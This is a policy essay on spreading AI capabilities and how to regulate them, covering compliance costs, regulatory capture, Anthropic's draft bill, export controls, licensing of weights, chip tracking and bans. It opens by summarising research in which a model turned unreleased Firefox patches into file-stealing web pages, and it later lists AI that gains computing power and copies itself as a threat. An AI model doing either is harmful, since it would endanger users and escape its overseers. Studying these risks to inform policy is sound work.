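A patch protects users only once they have installed it, and until then attackers can use it to find the flaw it fixes. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this by giving GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published in Firefox's code but not yet sent to users. The model worked out the underlying flaws and built web pages that could steal a file from anyone who visited them.

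The attacks worked on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took at most 48 hours, and the fastest took 12. In total, the researchers spent more than $100,000 on their Firefox work. Against the latest versions, GLM-5.3 also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which the researchers reported to Mozilla and Mozilla fixed on 27 October. Similar attacks on Chrome failed, even after about $100,000 of computing.

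Defenders in an early-access programme are therefore finished only when users are running the repaired version, and their deployment rate μ should account for the time that takes. If 1,000 organisations publish fixes quickly but their customers install them slowly, the programme gives attackers 1,000 clues, which they can use to find the flaws with a weaker model than the one that first found them. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. Firefox and Chrome now send updates every week, but a week is still much longer than 12 hours.

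### Where there is nothing to patch

Some attacks exploit weaknesses that people can't easily fix. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone. A company can require a second check before it sends money, but people everywhere rely on recognising voices, and a software update can't change that.

Biology is harder still because scientists have no vaccine for some viruses, such as HIV, and even a successful vaccine takes years to develop and distribute. If that takes five years on average (μ = 0.2) and skilled adversaries find substitutes at Commey's rate of 0.95, a six-month head start would succeed only 8 per cent of the time, and an endless one 17 per cent. Withholding a dangerous biological model would therefore help mainly by delaying attackers, since defenders could do little with a short head start.

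Withholding a model may also harm defenders less in biology than in software. Almost every organisation has software to protect, but far fewer people design vaccines or track outbreaks, so a developer could realistically check who they are and give them access through a hosted service. Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to help most those who can use the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. Among potential attackers in biology, that describes a trained scientist working alone better than a novice or a state weapons programme, so withholding the weights would be most likely to stop the lone scientist.

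## Do rules on AI development protect the largest companies from rivals?

A law meant to make AI safer can also make it harder to compete with the leading companies. Paying for the lawyers, tests and paperwork needed to comply takes a larger share of a small firm's income than of a large one's, even if nobody intended this. Large firms may also use their influence to get rules that suit them, which economists call regulatory capture, and this can happen whether or not the rules are disproportionately expensive for small firms.

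### What compliance costs

If a law cost every developer $2 million a year, the expense would equal 0.004 per cent of revenue for a company earning $50 billion and 20 per cent for one earning $10 million.

The best-known estimates are lower, but they are for a different sort of product. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, the Centre for European Policy Studies and two consultancies estimated that under the proposed AI Act, a firm selling a "high-risk" product, such as hiring software, might pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality-management system and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. For a firm with €10 million in revenue, that is 2.6 to 4 per cent of revenue in the first year and 0.7 per cent afterwards. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, used the top of the range to warn that such a firm could lose 40 per cent of its profit. That is right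 if the firm has a 10 per cent profit margin and no quality-management system, but many firms already have one.

Frontier developers have to pay for more demanding tests and security, but a company that can afford to train a frontier model can't be very small. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California and New York, costs about $140 million, so spending $2 million on compliance would add 1.4 per cent. A run at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million, so the same spending would add 14 per cent. The argument that compliance costs protect large companies from rivals is therefore much stronger against the EU's threshold than against the American ones.

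### Who is lobbying for what?

Accusations of regulatory capture are common in Washington. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recalls that Vice President JD Vance suggested in February 2025 that AI companies asking for regulation might simply want to crush future competitors. In July 2026, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House on AI, blamed calls for controls partly on "companies seeking regulatory capture", according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

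But the companies do not all want the same regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman also gave $26 million to MAGA Inc., which supports President Trump (Fortune, 2026). It would be odd for the president of a leading lab to spend so much fighting regulation if it reliably protected those labs.

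Companies also lobby for open weights. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, says that Microsoft organised the July letter defending them and that 235 companies signed it. Astral Codex Ten observes that nobody has admitted to leading the opposite campaign, but the researcher Nathan Lambert, in his newsletter Interconnects AI, accuses Anthropic of leading a campaign against Chinese models. He calls the fight over distillation largely a regulatory capture campaign, because the only remedies on offer would greatly benefit the companies asking for them. That benefit is a reason to examine the remedies closely, but it doesn't show that the complaint about fraudulent accounts is false.

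A company can also try to hold off rivals without government help. In October 2022, Sam Altman proposed to OpenAI's board that the company publish a small open model about as capable as GPT-3. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded", according to the email reproduced by Willison (2026).

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has asked for regulation more persistently than its rivals, so its draft law is useful evidence of what it wants. The company had been showing the draft to a few congressional offices when Politico published it on 16 October 2026. It would require outside evaluators to assess developers for catastrophic risk. But *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) points out that the evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock,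 of the Institute for Law & AI, predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court, which must consider how a block would hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the campaign group Encode, objected that the draft did not also tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The bill would override the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois and bar the department from setting stricter standards later.

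Very little in the draft would keep a rival out of the market. An audit by a self-certified evaluator would cost little, and a government would find a startup's models just as hard to block as Anthropic's. Hashim complains that Anthropic was protecting itself from the government, though he praises the draft's provisions on security, escaped models and automated AI research.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the harm thresholds came from California law and that the power to halt a model should be guarded against abuse. His concern about abuse is reasonable, since the president has ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Cimino also promised to rewrite the part about state laws. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) was not satisfied. In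 *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he says he thinks officials must be able to take a dangerous model down before arguing about it, because some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone.

Even a weak law could help a large company by lending it legitimacy. The company could tell customers that its models had passed a federally required audit, however easy the audit was, and Congress might consider the problem solved. Hashim fears that Anthropic's bill would have shut out stronger regulation in this way. Those who complain of capture and those who complain of weak rules both suspect the big labs of self-interest, but they would amend the bill in opposite directions.

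### Was Dean Ball predicting or proposing?

A dispute in July 2026 concerned a cruder way to exclude rivals. On 17 July, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had recently joined OpenAI, posted six observations about Moonshot's Kimi K3. In the fifth, as copied by onusoz (2026), he guessed that the Trump administration would eventually realise its "best strategy" was to create regulatory risk around Chinese open-weight models. He wrote that agencies could issue warnings that "needn't be that well justified", for example about possible backdoors, and regulated businesses would back away. He added that too much risk would scare off the big cloud companies and drive startups to "sketchier providers".

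Sacks asked whether Ball was advocating regulatory capture to benefit OpenAI. Ball answered that he had not been proposing such warnings as a good idea, according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026).

Ball was making a prediction, since the passage starts as a guess and ends with "I'd assume they will do some version of this". But he also called the plan the best one available and explained how much doubt to create, so people understandably read it as advice. Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* reproduces Ball's later explanation, in which Ball quotes his own warning from two years earlier that frontier AI might one day become too dangerous to publish openly. His doubts about open weights therefore predate his job at OpenAI.

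The prediction soon looked accurate. The AI Daily Brief's *The Fight Over Which AI Models You Can Use* (2026) summarises an Axios report that officials were secretly considering several measures against Chinese AI, including legal liability for companies that host the models. One source said the plan only had to create enough doubt to frighten regulated firms. Ball also pointed out that several federal departments had already stopped their employees from using Chinese AI. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, replied that Congress had restricted only DeepSeek's models and had allowed waivers.

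None of this shows that OpenAI was campaigning for such warnings. Brockman indicated to reporters on 23 July that he did not support a ban, and OpenAI later signed the open-weights letter. But the quarrel drew attention to vague warnings, a kind of rule that is unusually easy to abuse. A government that accuses Chinese labs of dumping, meaning selling below cost to ruin competitors, has to produce evidence of low prices and of harm. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) argues that vague warnings would give American companies the same protection without that evidence. Stout also doubts the dumping charge, since a lab that has given its weights away can hardly raise the price later to recover its losses.

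### The trouble with exemptions

Supporters of frontier laws respond to the worry about small firms by pointing out that the laws mostly don't apply to them. California's heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, for which a $2 million bill is less than 0.4 per cent of revenue.

But an exemption that protects small firms also leaves them unsupervised. If a rule costs *C* a year and legislators want it to take no more than a share *b* of any firm's revenue, they have to exempt every firm with revenue below

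*C*/*b*.

If compliance costs $2 million and the limit is 1 per cent of a firm's revenue, the cutoff is $200 million in revenue. Developers below it may include a follower lab that publishes powerful weights, a neolab with no product, and someone who removes the refusals from a downloaded model. Critics of proliferation fear these developers most. Lowering the cutoff to $10 million would cover more of them, but the smallest firms covered would then pay a fifth of their revenue to comply.

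The gap matters more for misuse than for the race between the leading labs, because a developer with no revenue can still publish a model that helps people attack hospitals.

Legislators can narrow the gap by making duties cheaper instead of lowering the cutoff for expensive ones. If registering a model and reporting serious incidents cost $20,000 a year, every firm with at least $2 million in revenue could comply within the 1 per cent limit. The regulator could require expensive tests only for models that show signs of dangerous ability. These rules would cover many small companies without ruining them, though they would still miss anonymous groups.

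### Should the rules attach to models or companies?

A year before the quarrel over Kimi K3, the Carnegie Endowment published *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), which argues that frontier rules should cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. The rules would apply to a company once its yearly spending on AI research or computing passed a set amount. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms develop frontier systems.

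Their main objection to compute thresholds is that training compute is becoming a poor guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, improved by using more computation on each answer. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed that month.

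Training compute is also getting harder to count. Developers used to spend about 1 per cent of it on the stages after pre-training, but by 2025 industry observers put the share at 10 to 20 per cent. Legislators would have to decide whether to include the computing used to generate artificial training data or to repeat part of a failed run. Two states could disagree about whether the same model was covered, and a company could count its compute in a way that kept it just under the threshold.

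A fixed threshold also reaches smaller firms as computing gets cheaper. If the amount of computing a dollar buys keeps growing by 30% a year, the $140 million run will cost about $10 million in ten years. To prevent this, SB 1047 included a condition that training must have cost at least $100 million.

The table compares a rule for models, with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, to a rule for companies, with an illustrative threshold of $1 billion in AI spending a year.

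| Developer | Model rule | Company rule |
|---|---|---|
| Leading lab releasing a small but very able model | Model missed | Covered |
| Rich lab with no product or revenue | Covered if it trains a large enough model | Covered if it spends enough |
| Small firm training a 10²⁶ FLOP model for $10 million in 2036 | Covered | Missed |
| Follower lab training with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Missed | Depends on its spending |
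| Group that removes a downloaded model's refusals | Missed | Missed |

A rule that applies to companies rather than individual models is better suited to supervising the leading labs. It can cover matters that have little to do with any one model, such as how a lab protects its research secrets or watches for sabotage by its own staff. A test based on spending would also cover a lab like Safe Superintelligence, which California's revenue test could miss. Small firms would remain exempt however cheap computing becomes, so the complaint about compliance costs hardly applies.

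For people worried about proliferation, that is also its weakness, because a rule on companies does not control what others do with published weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not claim that their approach should be the only one. It may also encourage a different kind of capture. One precedent they cite is financial regulation, where officials who deal with the same few firms for years can come to see problems as those firms do.

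### How a weak rule can make AI less safe

Some advocates prefer to regulate the uses of AI rather than its development, so that developers remain free to experiment. Large developers may then leave safety to their customers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this risk with two firms, a creator that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use.

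The creator raises the product's safety from zero to β₀, and the specialist then raises it to β₁. Each firm's cost grows with the square of the improvement it makes. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two firms share the revenue. In a simple case, each firm receives β₁, the creator's cost is β₀² and the specialist's is (β₁ − β₀)². Without regulation, each firm adds 0.5, because any further improvement would add more to its costs than to its revenue.

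| Minimum safety required | Creator's contribution | Final safety | Creator's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 from the specialist | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 1.2 from the specialist | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 0.6 from the creator, 1.2 from the specialist | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

*Worked example using the equations of Laufer and colleagues, with revenue shared equally.*

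A minimum of 0.9 makes the product less safe, even though it was already safer than that before the rule. The creator knows that the specialist must reach 0.9 or leave the market, so it stops spending on safety and leaves all the work to the specialist. A strict rule on the specialist alone improves safety, but the creator contributes only just enough to keep the specialist in business and takes all the profit. If the rule binds both firms, safety improves and both earn more than they did without it, because each can rely on the other to do its share.

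Laufer and colleagues find that a rule on specialists alone can backfire across a wide range of settings, if the creator would have invested in safety without the rule and the specialist would have made a profit. In one of their simulations, with three specialists, such a rule made two of the three products less safe. The result probably applies best to a small company that builds on a closed model and shares its revenue with the model's creator. A lab that gives its weights away earns nothing from the specialist, so under the paper's assumptions it would not have invested in safety even without the rule. Laufer and colleagues also assume that a specialist can make up for any neglect by the creator, which is optimistic for a startup that can't retrain the model.

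A weak rule on small firms can therefore help large ones even if no large firm lobbied for it. The EU's AI Act and the state frontier laws largely avoid this mistake because they place most duties for models on the models' creators.

### Which rules deserve the suspicion?

The capture argument is strongest against measures that shut out a rival without evidence that its product is dangerous. Vague official warnings are the clearest case, and a general ban on Chinese or open-weight models is another. Stout says a ban would give a few American firms a "legally protected moat". A ban would also shield them from some consequences of their own poor security, since it is their job to notice when somebody extracts millions of answers through fake accounts. Leading labs could also keep out rivals if they controlled who could enter the market. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed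 an industry self-regulatory body to test frontier models, according to Just Security. Whether it protected incumbents would depend largely on who wrote the tests and whether small labs had votes.

The argument is weak when applied to duties that fall only on the largest developers, such as publishing a safety framework or reporting on the internal use of their models. Those duties raise the leaders' costs but not those of their smaller rivals. Critics who say such laws achieve little may be right, but that is a different objection.

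Amodei wants mandatory tests for any sufficiently capable model, and these are harder to judge. They would apply to a small lab near the frontier as well as to Anthropic. They could also favour closed models, because a company that hosts its own model can pass by adding filters that would be useless on a downloaded copy. That advantage is justified if the tests measure a real difference in danger, but it would shield large companies from rivals if the tests measured how much paperwork a company could produce, or if the leading labs set the pass mark. A public body could reduce both risks by publishing its criteria, paying for the tests and letting developers appeal.

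## What could be done about the spread, and what would each measure cost?

Amodei's mandatory tests are one of many proposed measures for slowing the spread of AI or making it safer. The table lists nine, from mildest to strictest. Each affects only some of the routes by which AI spreads, so a government that adopted just one would leave many developers unaffected.

| Measure | Route it affects | Enforcement | Who pays | How it fails |
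|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration and incident reporting | All, for known developers | Fines | Developers, a little | Hidden developers don't register |
| Shared safety tools | New models from small labs | None, as use is voluntary | Taxpayers or large labs | Careless labs ignore them |
| Duties on hosts and repositories | Modified models and agents | Audits of hosts' records | Hosts and their customers | People run private copies |
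| Security for unreleased weights | Theft | Inspections and test attacks | Leading labs | One theft is permanent |
| Defences against distillation | Distillation | Companies watch their own traffic | Companies and honest users | Distillers use another model |
| Export controls | Foreign access to chips and closed models | Export licences and customs | Exporters and foreign buyers | Smuggling, and published weights |
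| Licensing before publication | Downloads | Tests, with power to block | Open-weight labs and their users | Foreign labs publish anyway |
| Chip tracking | Training from scratch | Registry and audits | Chip makers and buyers | Small clusters escape notice |
| Ban above a compute threshold | New frontier models | Inspectors in data centres | Everyone who would have benefited | Better algorithms and secret projects |

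### Registers, shared tools and hosts

A register would mainly give officials someone to contact at each developer. Developers releasing a model above some modest size would give a name, an address and an emergency contact, and would later report serious incidents. Barnett also wants them to report their models' capabilities and their stocks of chips, because otherwise somebody could train and release a dangerous model before officials knew it existed. Pseudonymous groups would not register, but hosts could then refuse to distribute their models.

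American courts could reject even a mild reporting duty. According to an analysis in Lawfare, judges used to be fairly lenient towards laws that made businesses disclose facts. That leniency became less certain in 2018, when the Supreme Court struck down a California law requiring crisis pregnancy centres to make disclosures about their services.

Shared tools would help small labs that neglect safety because they can't afford it, but not with developers who don't want their models to refuse requests. The data filter that O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested added little to the cost of training, but somebody still had to build it. If a public body spent $5 million on filters, tests and monitoring software, and 100 labs used them, that would cost $50,000 a lab.

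Companies that host modified models and agents, or provide access to them, have more influence over them than the original developer does. Stout, who opposes broad restrictions on open models, thinks firms that provide access to models are often best placed to act. A cloud host could check its customers' identities, keep records and cut off an agent after a credible complaint. A site that stores weights could remove models it knew to be dangerous. The hosts would pass the cost on to their customers, and might turn away small customers who didn't bring in enough business to justify the extra work.

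An operator with enough chips doesn't need a host. Holding a terabyte of weights takes thirteen H100s, which would cost $325,000 at an assumed $25,000 each. Most hobbyists couldn't afford that, but a successful criminal group could. Smaller models run on an ordinary gaming computer.

### Guarding models that nobody has released

Securing unreleased weights is probably the least controversial measure, because people who support open release do not defend theft. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a five-level security scale from the research institute RAND. No AI company at that time had reached the third level, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Stopping a capable state would require the fourth or fifth level.

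One simple defence is to limit how fast a server can send data out. A thief with a one-gigabit connection could copy a terabyte of weights in a little over two hours. At a megabyte a second, which is plenty for text, the same theft would take nearly twelve days, and somebody might notice. But a lab has more than one file to guard because, as Barnett points out, ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many chips and saves many intermediate versions. Most of the burden falls on the lab, including slower work for researchers who can no longer move files freely.

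Defences against distillation also burden honest customers, who may have to prove who they are or lose access to a model's reasoning. The benefit depends on how much the followers rely on distillation. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI did not think distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance, and that Nathan Lambert expected it to matter less as training methods changed. If they are right, even perfect defences would slow the followers only a little. Distillers blocked by one company may also just switch to a competitor's model.

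### What happened when Washington controlled a model

Export controls can apply to chips or to models. Chips are physical goods, so officials can stop a shipment. Foreigners can use a closed model over the internet without the model leaving the country, which makes it harder to decide what counts as an export.

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer in the world, including Americans.

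Once a model's weights are published, the government has no exporter to license or give orders to. Gomes notes that the Biden administration's export rule of January 2025 covered certain closed weights but excluded published ones. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May. An article in Just Security argues that controls on open models would force developers to check every customer, which would defeat the purpose of open access and do little about domestic misuse.

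The US government can still punish a foreign lab. Uren reports that in July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and placement on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American exporters can't supply without a licence. These measures could make Moonshot's next model harder to train, but they could not withdraw Kimi K3.

Stout wants the government to abandon export controls that don't achieve their aims. It is hard to judge whether the chip controls have achieved theirs. The followers have stayed only months behind despite the controls, but nobody can observe how close they would be with unlimited chips.

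### Licensing weights before publication

Under a licensing system, a developer would have to satisfy a regulator before publishing a model's weights. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) compares this to existing American approvals. Aviation officials certify an aircraft's design before anyone manufactures it, drug regulators review evidence in stages, and the operator of a nuclear reactor needs permission both to build it and to run it. The licensing system Mark and Scher describe could also cover training and hosted access.

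MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, recommends mandatory safety tests for all models instead of singling out Chinese ones. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (Tech Policy Press) agrees with the industry that a ban would be a terrible idea, but argues that there is no reason to exempt open models from duties to reduce risk.

The test would have to be very accurate. Suppose labs submit 20 strong open-weight models a year, of which two are too dangerous to publish. If the regulator catches 90 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly blocks 10 per cent of the others, half of the models it blocks will be harmless. It will also approve a dangerous model about every five years, which nobody can recall once it is published. A stricter test would miss fewer dangerous models but block more harmless ones.

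According to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026), the Trump administration already has a de facto licensing system. The administration had not published the framework by mid-October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Small labs can't comply with rules they haven't seen, and courts can't easily check whether officials are applying those rules fairly.

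### Are weights speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, so requiring a licence to publish model weights raises the question of whether a file of numbers is speech. The closest precedents come from disputes over encryption, which Rozenshtein (2024) recounts in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*.

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. Export rules required him to get the State Department's permission to share it, and the department refused permission for both the program and his paper about it. Bernstein sued, and a federal appeals court ruled for him. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The judges said their ruling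 did not cover object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs. The court then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled, so the ruling is not binding precedent, although other courts have borrowed its reasoning.

Rozenshtein thinks weights are much more like object code, because nobody can read billions of parameters and see what they do, as a programmer can with a few lines of source code. Mark and Scher agree about weights, though they expect courts to protect the training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss. Rozenshtein accepts that a restriction could violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model at all, just as a ban on selling a video game would, but he argues that most people use models on a company's servers and don't need the weights. This is less convincing for a researcher who studies a model's internal calculations, or for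 a hospital that can't send its records elsewhere.

Others expect courts to be more protective. *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) draws on *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which a Supreme Court majority indicated that the First Amendment protects how social media companies select what users see, as it protects newspapers' editorial judgement. Strict scrutiny would require the government to show a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that chatbots' answers deserve protection. However, when a mother sued Character.AI over her son's death, a district court refused to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds, and the parties later settled.

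Licensing might survive in court even if model weights count as speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept it as an "administrative prior restraint", a requirement for permission that comes with fair procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly, carry the burden of proof and allow prompt review by a judge. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system, since nobody knows how courts will rule. These protections would also make it harder for officials to favour their friends.

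Secrecy for AI research would be much harder to defend. Mark and Scher think the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They add that any new licensing agency would need a clear law from Congress and that its procedures might be too slow for AI. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, also concludes that the Supreme Court's rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open weights.

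### Why encryption escaped and uranium did not

The encryption controls failed before the courts had settled the legal status of code. Phil Zimmermann's program PGP spread over the internet from 1991, and its supporters later exported the source code as a printed book. Programmers abroad could write strong encryption themselves, and online shopping needed it, but American companies had to give foreign customers deliberately weakened versions. The government dropped most of the controls in 2000, but many websites still supported the weak versions, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could exploit them to break into supposedly secure connections.

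Controls on nuclear weapons have done much better. Nine states have such weapons, but no terrorist group is widely known to have obtained one. Secrecy helped at the start. Mark and Scher recount that in 1940 physicists based in America, led by Leo Szilard, began withholding papers, including one with a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and chose heavy water instead, which they could never get enough of.

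Most of the underlying physics was public, though, and a bomb also needs enriched uranium or plutonium. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, call enriched uranium a physical bottleneck. They point out that even with this bottleneck, control has taken an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

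| | Encryption in the 1990s | Nuclear weapons | Training a frontier model | Running published weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | None | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Tens of thousands of advanced chips | About a dozen chips, or fewer |
| Makers of key equipment | Not applicable | 6 to 59 for each controlled item | 1 to 3 at many steps | The same, but far less equipment is needed |
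| Cost of another copy | Almost nothing | Very high | Very high | Almost nothing |
| Ordinary users | Anyone who shops online | Few | Few | Thousands of companies |

*Numbers of nuclear and chip suppliers from Belfield.*

Training a frontier model resembles enriching uranium in that it requires specialized equipment, and it may be even easier to control because so few companies make that equipment. Published weights are more like encryption software, which is easy to copy. A control that works on training can therefore fail completely on a model once its developer publishes the weights.

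### Tracking chips

Belfield proposes giving every advanced chip a unique identity, recording each sale in a registry, and auditing owners at random. Suppose an owner has registered 100,000 H100s and inspectors ask to see 300 of them. If the owner has secretly moved 1,000, enough to perform about 10²⁵ operations in a year, the inspectors have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. The chance falls to 4 per cent if the owner has moved only 13. Tracking could expose a sizeable secret training project, but would rarely find a small group running a downloaded model.

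Future chips could also report their own location. Barnett wants this function to be permanent and hard to tamper with, so that a chip stops working if its location can't be verified. He would limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips, so that they rent computing from large data centres instead. Chip makers would pay for the new features, and small labs would lose some independence.

### Banning the largest training runs

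In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November Casar said a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress.

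A ban on models with dangerous traits addresses the danger directly, but inspectors may not discover a trait until after training. They can count chips and computation beforehand, so proposals that depend on inspection usually set a compute threshold. Either kind of ban would forgo whatever medicines, discoveries and savings the banned models would have produced. An American ban alone would also stop the three leading companies but not most of their followers. The followers would probably slow down without new models to imitate, but they would eventually overtake the leaders.

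### Could governments lose the ability to stop?

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates halting the development of superintelligence. In *The Closing Window*, he asks the narrower question of whether governments could still restrain AI if they later decided it had become too dangerous.

He assumes a system in which states prohibit training above a compute threshold and move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. They track new chips from the factory, restrict research that would make the threshold useless, and let rival states verify all this. People can keep using existing models, because he does not consider those catastrophically dangerous. He applies that term to any system that could cause a catastrophe, substantially help to build a system that would, or be modified to do either.

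Barnett identifies fifteen ways in which governments could lose this option. He considers four of them reversible, such as the political influence of AI companies and states' refusal to accept inspections. Six would be difficult to reverse, including the spread of untracked chips, advances in distributed training and society's dependence on AI. He rates these five almost impossible to reverse:

- continued progress in algorithms
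- a new kind of AI that needs far less training compute, or models that become dangerous by computing for longer on each problem
- the training of a catastrophically dangerous model
- the release of such a model
- the release of AI that can obtain computing power and copy itself without human help

Training a dangerous model is on the list even if nobody publishes the model. Its developer could promise to delete it, but there is no known way to prove to a rival state that no copies remain. Governments would then have to monitor both training and any cluster that could run the model, including small ones.

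Progress in algorithms is a problem because the system has to leave small clusters alone. Suppose it allows anyone to own 16 H100s without monitoring. Those could perform about 2 × 10²³ operations in a year. If a dangerous model currently needs 10²⁷, the time until an unmonitored cluster could train one in a year is

log(10²⁷ / (2 × 10²³)) / log(*r*),

where *r* is the yearly fall in the compute required. At a 3-fold fall this is nearly eight years, and at a 10-fold fall less than four. If restrictions on research cut the fall to 1.3-fold, it is about 32 years. A compute threshold therefore buys only a few years unless governments also restrict research, which is the part of the plan most likely to offend both scientists and courts.

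Barnett recommends acting early because nobody can tell in advance where the points of no return are. Officials don't know how many untracked chips would be too many, or, before a model is trained, what it will be able to do. His immediate proposals are milder than a ban: tracking chips, keeping their production concentrated, developing ways to monitor their use, requiring reports from labs, and beginning talks with China.

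This is an argument about insurance. If there is a probability *p* that governments will someday need to restrain AI, and a probability *q* that they will be unable to without early action, then preparations costing *C* are worthwhile when

*p* × *q* × *V* > *C*,

where *V* is the harm that restraint would prevent. With *p* at 10 per cent and *q* at 30 per cent, spending $10 billion makes sense if restraint would prevent more than about $330 billion in harm. A major catastrophe would easily exceed that. But *C* should also include the danger that a government will use the same machinery to control its opponents or protect favoured companies, and that is much harder to price than a chip registry.

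Part of the plan may already be out of date. Under Barnett's definition, a model that substantially speeds up AI research can count as catastrophically dangerous, and METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. If such models meet the definition, it is already too late for the easier version of the plan, which leaves existing models alone.

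### Models published abroad

No national law can stop a lab in another country from publishing weights. An article in Just Security argues that if the United States shut down its open-weight development, it would probably not slow China and would send governments, universities and startups around the world to Chinese models. Some officials respond that America should drop its safety rules to stay ahead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that a lead gained this way does not last, citing a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months.

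China may restrict its own labs. Uren describes reports from July 2026 that Beijing was considering export controls on AI, including open-weight models. Chinese labs have published weights partly to win acceptance abroad, but Uren doubts that a government that values control so highly will long tolerate powerful models whose safeguards are easy to remove. Chinese regulators could also use export controls to keep the best models for the state, and countries that had built services on Chinese weights would lose access to future versions.

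Belfield proposes an international agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites. It would check whether each country properly regulates frontier training, and only countries that passed could import advanced chips. The United States and its allies might also train frontier models together in one secure project. Access to chips gives countries a reason to join, but that reason is weaker if they can smuggle chips or make their own. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades, and says the case for them would be much weaker if algorithms or distributed training improved significantly.

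A treaty restricting research would need still more intrusive checks. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible measures to support one, including rewards for whistleblowers, resident auditors, software that monitors researchers' work devices, and international search warrants. Some of these have precedents. The United States has kept full-time inspectors at its nuclear power plants since 1978, and the Chemical Weapons Convention lets member states request short-notice inspections that the inspected state cannot refuse, though no state has ever requested one.

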